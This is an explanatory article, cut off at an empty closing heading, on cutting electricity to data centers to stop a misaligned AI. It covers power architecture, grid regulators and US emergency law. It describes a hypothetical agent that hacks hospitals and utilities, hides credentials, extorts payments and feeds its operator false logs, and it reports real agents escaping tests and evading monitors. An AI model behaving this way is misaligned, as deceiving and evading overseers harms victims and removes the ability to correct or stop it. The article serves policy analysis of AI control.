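# Cutting electricity to data centers as a way to halt misaligned AI

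## How a data center is powered and what cutting the power does

Cutting the electricity to data centers is one proposed way to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people can no longer control by other means. A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Developers train the largest AI models in data centers and run them there for customers, and both activities stop when the computers lose power. The utility, which owns the wires and breakers that serve the site and bills it for electricity, could disconnect it from the grid. The site's own staff could switch off the machines, or a government could order either of them to act.

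The concern is usually a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The case for a power cut arises when people lose control of such a system. Misalignment alone would hardly justify one, since a developer can normally stop a faulty program from a keyboard. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow.

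The definition is about oversight, whatever the system's motives. A program that spreads across rented servers because someone wrote its instructions badly would qualify if nobody could constrain it and the harm was serious. People can disagree about how much constraint is adequate, and Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A utility or ministry able to cut the power would therefore have no agreed point at which to do so.

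### Turing's remark of 1951

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by cutting its power predates data centers. The mathematician Alan Turing raised it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in a talk entitled "Can Digital Computers Think?". He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought people should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing mentioned turning off the power only in passing, as a concession, and did not recommend it as a safeguard or claim that it would work. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

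Turing's talk was the third in a series by five British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the surviving texts. The first speaker, Douglas Hartree, had assured listeners that a computer blindly carries out what its programmer has thought out. Turing disagreed, arguing that people may give a machine its orders without knowing what the consequences will be. That is still a good reason to want a switch outside the program. But switching computers off was simpler in 1951. Maurice Wilkes, who closed the series, said that the electronic digital computers then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand.

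### From the transmission line to the chip

A large modern data center has many switches, and they belong to different people. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, sets out a standard design that grid planners can use to estimate what equipment a site of a given size will need. Real sites depart from this design, but the order of the parts is typical.

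High-voltage transmission lines bring electricity to one or more substations that serve the site. A substation holds the meter, protective equipment, devices that can disconnect the site, and transformers that lower the voltage to between about 12,000 and 35,000 volts. Switchgear then divides the supply among separate cables, called feeders. Each feeder runs to a "power pod", a block of equipment that supplies a fixed share of the computers. In the paper's worked examples, each pod supplies 2.5 megawatts.

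Inside the pod, a second transformer lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 volts in the arrangement that *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes. The power then goes through an automatic transfer switch, which can connect the pod to either the grid or its own standby generator. Next, it reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics power the computers for the seconds or minutes before the generator takes over. Distribution units pass the power to the racks, the metal frames that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it to direct current at about 48 volts. Finally, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a regulator beside the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the computing for AI, lowers the 48 volts to less than one.

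Someone can interrupt the supply at almost every step along this path. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Point of interruption | Who normally controls it | What happens when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers at the utility substation | Utility, sometimes on the grid operator's instruction | The whole site loses grid power; batteries and generators take over |
| Site switchgear and feeders | Data center operator | One part of the site loses grid power; its batteries and generators take over |
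| Generator and transfer switch | Data center operator | No backup generation; if grid power is also off, batteries last for minutes |
| Emergency power-off | Anyone in the room who can reach it | Equipment in that room stops, usually at once |
| Rack distribution unit | Owner of the servers or of the building | One rack or part of a rack stops |
| Server and chip | Owner of the servers, usually through software | One machine stops |

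People outside a data center can cut its grid power by opening a few utility breakers, without the consent of anyone inside. However, the site's backup equipment is designed to withstand that loss. When grid power fails, the transfer switch starts the generators, which keep the computers running until the fuel runs out, so a utility that wants the computers off sooner needs someone on the site to stop the engines.

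An emergency power-off is a button or switch, often near an exit, that removes power from the equipment in a room so that staff or firefighters can work there safely. It normally acts downstream of the generators and disconnects the UPS as well, so backup power doesn't keep the equipment running. A large site could have many of these switches. In the Argonne paper, Challa and colleagues calculate that an example site with 500 megawatts of computing would have 200 pods in 34 data halls, with 200 generators and 800 UPS modules. If each hall had its own emergency switch, people would have to press 34 of them to cut power to all the halls, and the switches were not installed with the expectation that a computer system might resist being shut down.

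Redundancy makes the power harder to cut. The same 500-megawatt design has three large transformers to carry the load and a fourth in reserve, so the site keeps running if any one of them is taken out. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes designs that replace the central UPS with batteries in individual racks, which could save about 10 percent of the energy that the power system consumes. In such a building, an emergency switch would stop the servers at once only if its circuit also disconnected every rack's batteries.

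### The utility, the grid operator, the regulator and the data center

The utility operates the wires and breakers up to the data center's connection, and the data center operator runs the equipment beyond it. A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region, as ERCOT does in Texas and PJM does in much of the eastern United States. It can give instructions to utilities and power plants, but it generally relies on the utility to open the breaker that serves a particular customer.

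In the United States, state commissions oversee utilities' service to customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory once FERC approves them. The legal blog Power & Pipes reports that NERC has also issued an alert at its highest level of severity about large loads, meaning single sites with very high demand. The alert is not a standard, but it calls for immediate attention from many companies registered with NERC.

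Much of this activity aims to keep data centers connected. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, describes an ERCOT rule for how large computing sites should stay on the grid through short disturbances in voltage and frequency. A draft NERC white paper recommends the rule as a baseline for wider requirements. Engineers worry that hundreds of megawatts of demand might disappear at once and unbalance the system. Challa and colleagues say a connection study must examine the simultaneous loss or return of large blocks of load. A grid operator ordered to black out a large AI site would have the same worry and might prefer to cut the power in stages.

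None of these bodies can tell from a meter, which shows only megawatts, whether the computers are training a model, answering customers' questions or keeping a hospital's records. Even the building's owner may not know. A draft of NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) sorts sites by who owns the building and the equipment. In some, one company owns both the building and the computers. In a leased data center, the building's owner provides space, cooling and power to several companies, which may own just the racks and servers, or the UPS too. In a mixed arrangement, the landlord owns some of the batteries and the tenant owns the others. A landlord can therefore shut off a tenant's supply and still leave the tenant's batteries running. Whether the landlord, the utility or the state may lawfully shut off the supply is a separate question.

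### What stops and what survives

If every source of power fails, including batteries and generators, computation stops almost immediately. The servers' working memory, including the memory attached to the GPUs, loses its contents because it needs continuous power to hold them. Computers in Turing's day had the same weakness. According to Jones, the engineer Freddie Williams explained in the fourth talk of the BBC series that the cathode-ray tubes in the Manchester computer's memory kept their data only because the machine regularly rewrote it.

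A model survives a power cut because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds, are stored on drives that keep their contents without power. To run the model, a server copies the weights into memory, and it can do so again when power returns. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single large drive. Developers normally keep several copies, often in more than one building.

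Cutting the power erases work in progress, such as the conversation a model was processing or results a program had not yet saved. For an AI agent, a program that repeatedly calls a model to carry out a task, the damage depends on where the agent stores its notes. The controlling program may run on an ordinary server in another city. In that case, the blackout makes its request fail, and it can send the request again to a different site. Investigators may lose a good deal of evidence, because the erased memory could have shown what the system was doing when the power was cut.

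Cutting the power only pauses the system. When power returns, the servers start up, and the software that manages them may relaunch interrupted jobs automatically. To make the pause last, people have to keep the breakers open and the generators off. Before restoring power, they also have to isolate the storage, secure or delete the weights, and close the accounts that a person or program could use to restart the system.

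In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorization, according to the September 2026 Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Without one, such a chip could stay idle after the electricity came back. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against circumvention, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

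### Training and serving

The effect of a cut depends on what the site was doing. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results at every step, so losing a substantial part of them usually halts the whole run. Developers limit the lost work by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model and the information needed to resume. If they save one every hour, a blackout sets them back at most an hour of work plus the time to restart. But the run cannot continue until the site or an equivalent one has power.

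Serving, also called inference, means running a trained model to do work. A company that serves a popular model runs many copies, which handle separate requests, and can spread them over several data centers. If one site loses power, the others take over as many of its requests as they have capacity for. The service slows down or turns some customers away, but the model keeps running. Axios likewise says of powerful systems in general that companies can turn off individual servers but have no single switch that shuts down a whole system.

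A power cut is therefore most effective against a model that is still in training at one site and has not spread. But at that stage its developers know least about what the finished model can do, and the case for blacking out an expensive facility is weakest. By the time the model has done enough harm in the outside world to justify a blackout, it is probably running at many sites.

### The argument for electricity as a lever

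Advocates of using the energy system for AI safety point to the size of the sites. According to NERC's draft, many new data centers exceed 100 to 500 megawatts each, and proposed AI training campuses reach one to two gigawatts or more. Projects this large need land, transformers, permits and a grid connection, so they are hard to hide or move. Software is easier to hide and move, and chips can be smuggled across borders. The advocates conclude that governments can use electricity to control the largest AI projects in a way that they cannot control the programs themselves.

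Advocates also propose using control over the electricity supply to regulate data centers before resorting to a shutdown. A government could require companies to disclose what a site will run before it gets a connection, have inspectors check the disclosure, and make a working shutdown procedure a condition of supply. The advocates cite Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public utility, whose tariff for cryptocurrency computing lets it reduce a customer's demand to 5 percent of the recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The tariff's purpose is unrelated to AI, and reducing what a site draws from the grid does not guarantee that its computers stop, but the tariff shows that a utility can single out one kind of computing and attach conditions to its electricity.

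Another argument for a physical switch is that it fails for different reasons than software does. An AI system that had deceived its monitors or taken over the accounts that manage its servers would still depend on fuel deliveries, breakers and people with keys. It would have to deal with all of these before it could act openly, and the extra preparation would give people more time to notice. This is the best part of the argument, because it gives the switch some value even if nobody ever uses it. The argument assumes that the switch is independent, which is doubtful wherever the same network controls the servers, the cooling and the breakers.

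Ulrik Horn, who describes himself as an expert in the electric grid, writes that the grid already has "kill switches", that regulators could plausibly require them for data centers on grounds of grid health alone, and that such rules attract far less public attention than AI laws do. The switches do exist, but most of those on the grid side are breakers that trigger a data center's backup generators when they cut the power. It is also unclear whether the lack of public attention is an advantage, because a rule adopted for grid health may not give anyone the authority to use the switches for anything else.

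Advocates of the broader case expect cutting power to be weak against systems that are small, cheap, dispersed or abroad, and against sites that generate their own electricity. They propose it as one of several layers of defense.

### The argument that unplugging fails

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* began with a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked the author that question. It names six properties that make a system hard to switch off, and argues that enough of any one can be sufficient on its own.

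Two of the six concern time. A system may gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or it may gain power or do harm without anyone noticing, in which case nobody would know to cut the electricity. Axios reports that OpenAI's revised emergency procedure has responders pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A decision to cut electricity that has to pass through a ministry, a grid operator and a utility would probably take longer. Axios also reports a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them in all ten trials and missed half of them in all ten.

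Robustness is the property most relevant to cutting power. Engineers try to remove every single point of failure from important software, and according to the essay, they plan for someone cutting power to some of their machines. This redundancy protects a service equally from accidents and deliberate shutdowns. Expansion makes a shutdown harder, because software copies easily and each copy has to be found. *Stopping Superintelligence* raises the related difficulty of defining what has to be off before the system counts as off. A machine may build other machines or hire other agents to carry on its work, and these would keep going after the original had lost power.

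Another property is dependence. If hospitals, banks and employers rely on a system, switching it off hurts them, and they will resist. The essay's author expects dependence to matter sooner than the other properties, and thinks people's emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as their economic need. The sixth property is defense, meaning that a system might use cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection against those who try to disable it. The author considers faster ways to shut down servers or data centers "a minor palliative" at best, and thinks the reliable remedy is to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug.

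The two sides agree that a switch works badly against a system with copies in many places, and that people should prepare before a crisis. They disagree about how likely it is that a dangerous system will still depend on a few identifiable sites when people recognize the danger. If it does, the remaining obstacles are backup power, legal authority and disruption for everyone else who uses those sites, and planners can work on all three in advance. Somani and colleagues at RAND give a reason to doubt that this dependence will last, warning that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

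## Who could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI agent in a leased US data center

No act of Congress gives anyone a general power to halt a dangerous AI system once it is running. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), state AI laws do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system either, because they only require companies to report, assess or disclose. A US official who wanted to cut power to a data center would have to rely on a law written for another purpose, most obviously electricity law.

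In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab released on 28 October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system in a leased US data center. They accept that a court might eventually order a shutdown.

The paper considers only American authority over American sites that serve models. Serving a model takes far less computing than training one, so an escaped agent could run in a building much smaller and less conspicuous than the giant campuses that make cutting power look like a good way to stop it. The paper also excludes any agent that can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Cutting power is unlikely to stop such an agent, according to the paper, and some agents already seem able to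 move to almost any device.

The remaining case is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. This is milder than the cases in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which sorts catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be impossible.

### The agent and the companies around it

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI developer's model for private use. The developer does not publish the model's weights. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations, then runs the resulting agent on capacity it rents in a leased data center. The license covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

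Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It begins to extract payments presented as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

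Several companies could in principle intervene. The developer understands the base model but has no access to the machines. The firm has access but sees no reason to use it. The landlord and the utility control the power but cannot tell what the racks are computing.

The weak point of the scenario is that the agent has an apparently legitimate owner, the firm. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure because the latter two have owners whom the authorities can order to act, but this agent has one too. Once a few hospitals and the police have called, the firm could ask its landlord to switch off the racks, and nobody would need a statute. The question of who else could lawfully cut the power becomes urgent only if the firm disbelieves the callers or doesn't want to listen. That is plausible for a while, which could mean an afternoon or weeks,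 since the firm's logs are clean and its product appears to be working.

### Six rungs, with the grid at the end

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the costliest response and the least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
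| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and removal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that people do not know about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
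| 5 | Compulsory network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the landlord | Many private parties have to cooperate, one missed path defeats the effort, and the legal powers fit badly or have no track record |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

In the hypothetical, the false logs defeat the first step, the hidden credentials the second, and the license terms the third. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of the same problems in real systems. Agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

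People would cut grid power only after more targeted responses had failed. The developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The agent might have taken control of the monitoring and credentials the developer relied on. Or the people concerned might not agree in time that they had lost control. All of these failures are very unlikely to happen together by accident, but Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to cause them, by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown and by tampering with the computers that would carry it out.

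The last two steps could arguably be reversed. Cutting the network is less destructive than cutting the power, but it requires the cooperation of every company with a cable into the building, while a utility has to open only a few breakers. An official with one hour to act might reasonably try the utility first, if the law allowed it.

Every measure that depends on American authority is limited by the availability of computers abroad. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that emergency overrides at different layers can deal with some problems, but that AI systems can run on computers the United States does not control.

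### Finding the machines and stopping the generators

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order today, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

The events of July 2026 show how hard it can be to locate an agent. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability got out onto the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A firm with falsified logs would find this harder than OpenAI did, since OpenAI was examining its own test on its own systems.

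*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes finding the hardware among the tasks of an emergency shutdown. The paper treats switching off an AI as relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centers, and harder if many copies are running on consumer machines or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building "could be trivially easy" and might mean literally pulling a plug. This is compatible with the Brown finding because Vermeer is describing the physical act, while Colgan and colleagues are asking who may order it and whether that person would know which building to choose.

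Even the right building may hold only part of the agent, because its controlling program can run elsewhere. In the same article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says that program is perhaps 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. The imagined firm runs its own fine-tuned model, so a replacement might be less suited to the work, but the stolen credentials would remain usable.

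An order to the utility to cut power would not cover a data center's backup generators, which belong to the landlord or its tenants. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. In one, according to Quartz (2026), sites in Fairfax County, Virginia, switched to their generators en masse. To shut down the generators too, officials would need legal authority to turn off equipment on the customer's side of the meter.

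### Section 202(c): making electricity flow

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The government may use it when the United States is at war, or when it determines that there is an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel, water or equipment, or "other causes". The text gives the power to "the Commission", but the Department of Energy now issues the orders. It can do so without notice or a hearing, which makes the section fast enough for stopping an escaped AI agent.

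An escaped agent causes no shortage of electricity, so a lawyer for the department would have to rely on the phrase "other causes". The phrase ends a list of problems with electricity supply, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things of the same kind, even if it could cover nearly anything when read alone. The department's regulations also support the narrower reading. PJM (2024) quotes a passage from them that deals entirely with whether customers will get their electricity. Under that passage, a prolonged shortage caused by poor planning can count as an emergency, but a dispute over the price or terms of service generally cannot unless a failure of supply is imminent.

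In wartime this difficulty would disappear, because the section then requires no finding about supply. The larger difficulty, the limit on what the department may order, would remain. The department may require "such temporary connections of facilities and such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" as it judges best. Those terms describe making electricity or moving it to someone, not taking a customer off the grid. The neighboring provisions are also more concerned with supplying power than cutting it off. One lets the Commission order a utility to connect its lines to somebody else's. Another covers disconnection, but only requires that certain temporary emergency connections be removed when the emergency ends.

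A determined lawyer could still argue that the power to direct "delivery" includes the power to direct electricity elsewhere. In a real shortage, an order to supply hospitals could well leave less for a data center, and the section leaves the choice of measures to the department's judgment. But without a shortage, cutting off the data center would be the whole purpose of the order rather than a side effect. A court might accept the argument after a disaster, but a utility's lawyer asked to approve it at short notice would have good reason to hesitate.

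The same section directs the Commission to make utilities plan for shortages in a way that treats customers "without undue prejudice or disadvantage". The word "undue" leaves room to treat a dangerous customer differently. But Congress was concerned with sharing scarce electricity fairly, which is a very different purpose from cutting off one building because of the software inside it.

### The orders of January 2026

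The Department of Energy used section 202(c) on data centers in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. On 22 January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators asking them to be ready to use backup generation, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). Two days later, the department issued an order to ERCOT in Texas, which had applied for one.

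According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the order authorized ERCOT to direct backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run. ERCOT could do so only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, when a grid operator is about to disconnect customers or has begun to. The authority took effect immediately and ended at 11:59 p.m. on 27 January.

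The Department of Energy (2026) issued two more orders on 26 January, one to PJM and one to Duke Energy in the Carolinas. Its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* notice for Duke Energy (2026) has the same conditions as the Texas notice and expires on 30 January.

The US Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). The estimate doesn't show how much of that capacity ran during the storm. The Texas order exempted generators that served a critical reliability or backup need, including those at defense sites.

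Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called the approach novel and reported that it put grid reliability ahead of pollution rules, which could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel emissions. Under section 202(c), if a company has to break an environmental rule to comply with an order, the breach does not count as a violation. But an order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days unless the department renews it, and it may require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency.

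The orders are somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to unplug an AI system, because they show that the department can act within days and is willing to use the section on equipment that belongs to a utility's customers. But they worked by keeping data centers running on their own generators, and a site that starts its generators would also keep computing after a cut in its grid supply. An order to run a generator is plainly an order for "generation", but it is hard to describe an order to leave one off that way.

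A utility would also have less legal protection for a shutdown. The section shields a company from liability under environmental law, but not from a data center's lawsuit over lost business, so a utility that obeyed a doubtful order would be taking a risk on the government's behalf.

### Section 215A: attacks on the grid

In December 2015, Congress added another emergency power, Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which deals with attacks on the grid. The Department of Energy (2018) has published procedures for using it. The President must first give the Energy Secretary a written directive identifying a "grid security emergency". The Secretary may then issue "such orders for emergency measures as are necessary" in the Secretary's judgment to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure.

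This wording suits a shutdown much better because it isn't limited to orders to make electricity flow, and it covers any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center on the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. If so, the Secretary could order the utility to open its breakers and the data center to leave its generators off.

The problem is that the U.S. Code limits the emergency to a direct physical attack, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse, or a malicious act "using electronic communication". An electronic act counts only if it could disrupt devices or networks essential to the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, and if the disruption would significantly harm that reliability. Imminent danger of such an act and its effects is enough, so the President would not have to wait for an outage.

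An agent that attacked only hospitals, banks or government offices would fall outside the definition, however much harm it did. The agent in the Brown hypothetical has also broken into utilities, so the answer depends on which of their systems it reached. The President would have a good case for imminent danger if it had reached the systems that control high-voltage lines or large power plants, but a poor one if it had reached only billing records. The infrastructure must also be part of the bulk-power system, which the Act defines to exclude local distribution. An agent that could black out one town through its neighborhood lines might not qualify.

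The meaning of "malicious" is also in some doubt, because the section does not define it. Breaking into computers and extracting money looks malicious whoever does it. The word less clearly fits an agent that damages a control system while pursuing a badly worded instruction, when no person intended harm. This doubt would probably not stop a President who wanted to act, but the data center's lawyers would raise it.

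Orders under section 215A last for up to 15 days. The Secretary can reissue them, but each renewal needs a new written directive from the President, who must also notify the relevant committees of Congress. Fifteen days without power would be long enough to find and isolate the stored weights. A company that complies gets the same protection as under section 202(c) and is also protected from penalties for breaking reliability rules, but people can still sue it for gross negligence.

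The Secretary can invoke section 202(c) in a fairly wide range of emergencies but can hardly use it to cut power. Section 215A would let the Secretary cut power, but only to protect the grid. Officials therefore have a stronger legal case for cutting power to an agent that threatens a substation than to one that is shutting down intensive care units.

### State commissions and the utility's own terms

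State commissions, which oversee utilities' service, would need authority under their own state's law to disconnect a customer who pays its bills and whose equipment works properly. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which deals with reliability standards, preserves states' existing authority to ensure "the safety, adequacy, and reliability of electric service" within their borders, provided that they do nothing inconsistent with a federal standard, but it gives them no new powers.

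A commission's authority also concerns electric service. It could argue that an agent inside a utility's control room threatens the safety of that service, but it would have more trouble making that argument about an agent that had stolen a hospital's passwords. Texas has a law specifically on disconnecting large loads, but it is for grid emergencies.

Federal regulators could also delay a state order. NERC or any other affected party can ask them to decide whether a state's action is inconsistent with a reliability standard. The regulators have 90 days to decide, and after consulting the state they can suspend its action in the meantime. A data center owner would have to show that the order has some connection with a reliability standard, and the sudden loss of a very large customer might be enough.

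A utility acting on its own could not use its usual grounds for disconnecting a customer to stop an escaped agent. Its terms of service, which a state commission usually approves, typically allow disconnection for nonpayment after a warning, and immediate disconnection if the customer's wiring is dangerous or disturbs the supply to others. The agent's servers are electrically ordinary, so they would not create such a hazard or disturbance. The utility's customer in a leased data center is also normally the landlord, who has done nothing wrong and may never have heard of the agent, which is another company's software.

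Utilities and commissions could write special terms of service in advance, as Hydro-Québec did for cryptocurrency computing. If those terms allowed disconnection for dangerous software, someone other than the utility would need to decide when the software was dangerous.

### Going to court

If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. They regard cutting power from the grid as a weak backstop at best. A court order has the great advantage of going straight to the company that controls the equipment. A judge could order the landlord to switch off the firm's racks, including any batteries, leave them off, and preserve the drives as evidence.

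Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge may grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. But the applicant has to identify the right defendant and bring evidence. In this case the defendant's own records would show that nothing had happened, so the government would have to build its case from the victims' records and persuade a judge to believe those instead.

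It would also need a legal claim to base the order on, most naturally under the laws against computer intrusion or wire fraud. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing these laws against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. But the firm in the hypothetical did not mean to break into anything, at least outside its legitimate business, and software cannot be a defendant. A judge might well find a way around these problems, but arguing the case would take time.

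Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports that disconnection could take so long that the agent copies itself elsewhere first. An agent that can copy itself within minutes would escape almost any legal process, and the white paper excludes such agents for that reason. An agent that needs several days to find suitable hardware and move its weights might still be in the building when the court order arrives. The court route is therefore useful against slow agents, and better preparation by prosecutors and judges would make it useful against somewhat faster ones.

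### The other tenants

A leased data center may house the computers of many companies that have nothing to do with the agent. If the utility cuts power and the backup generators start, these tenants may notice little, but the agent will also keep running. To stop it from outside the building, officials would have to stop the generators too, which would shut down every other tenant's computers.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, expects the cost of stopping legitimate uses of AI along with a dangerous one to be "enormous", according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. Cutting power to a leased building could also harm companies that use no AI, possibly including some of the agent's victims. A hospital fighting off the agent's intrusion, for example, could lose its own records system.

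The landlord can cut power more precisely than the utility, because it knows which racks the firm rents and can shut off only those. This is another reason to seek a court order against the landlord rather than the utility. The narrower order is also easier to justify to a judge, who will weigh the harm it would do to others. This approach fails if the agent has spread to other tenants' machines or if the landlord's own control systems can no longer be trusted. Someone would then have to decide whether to accept the wider damage of a broader shutoff, and none of the electricity laws contains a rule for that decision.

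### Acting first and settling the law later

One objection is that nobody would consult the Federal Power Act in a real catastrophe. The Energy Secretary would call the utility, the utility would cut the power, and lawyers would argue for years afterward about whether it was legal.

A federal order has already led an AI company to withdraw models, though without a catastrophe. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do it. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic disputed the reasons but complied, and restored worldwide access on 1 July after training a filter against the weakness that had alarmed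 officials.

Officials evidently can stop an AI system before explaining why. But the June directive, a shutdown on the third rung of the Brown ladder, went to a company that was easy to find, controlled its own models and had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The developer can't control the hypothetical escaped agent, and the government would have to persuade a landlord and a utility instead. Both would face claims from their own customers if they obeyed an unlawful order, and the government might have to send people to stop the generators.

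Colgan and colleagues concede part of the objection. They write that officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency, but that the case for grid disconnection does not depend on one. They are concerned with an agent that is stealing from hospitals and has not yet threatened the country. This reply is fair, but it narrows their finding. The legal gap matters most in cases where waiting a few days is most tolerable and where harm to innocent tenants weighs most heavily against a blackout. A slow, careful procedure may be right for some of those cases.

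Nobody can be sure which kind of case they are in. An agent that is only extracting payments this week may be gathering resources for something worse. If officials will override the law only in an obvious catastrophe, a capable agent has a strong reason to hide the danger it poses until a power cut would no longer work.

Even clear authority might not make people act. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. Stopping the escalator would have caused little disruption and the danger was in plain view, whereas someone deciding whether to black out a data center would face major disruption and disputed evidence.

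Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws a similar lesson from OpenAI, whose board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. That dispute is only a loose analogy for an escaped agent, but an order to shut down a profitable system would meet opposition from some of the same kinds of people.

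If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* emphasizes money as the reason for delay. It argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue, and that when models in tests planned to steal their own weights, companies found grounds to dismiss each incident. Anthropic provided a partial counterexample in June 2026 when it took two major models offline within hours, but it did so because a government ordered it to, on evidence the company considered thin.

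Perez's study of past incidents suggests that better law would solve only part of the problem. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reports of harm from AI. Perez kept 1,213 of them, and in about 80 percent of those nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but for agentic systems it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. Machine coding of incident reports is a rough method, and few of the incidents can have resembled the Brown hypothetical. Still, the result fits the case of a leased data center, where the generators would start if the utility cut power under a lawful order.

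Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure level, and a duty to maintain a working means of stopping an agent at each site where someone could halt it. The duty addresses a complaint by Colgan and colleagues that current policy concentrates on who should decide to stop a system and neglects how anyone would carry out the decision. According to DW, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the AI company disable or throttle its own processes and involves no physical switch. This would not stop an agent whose developer has already lost access to the machines it runs on.

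## The Texas grid operator's power to disconnect data centers

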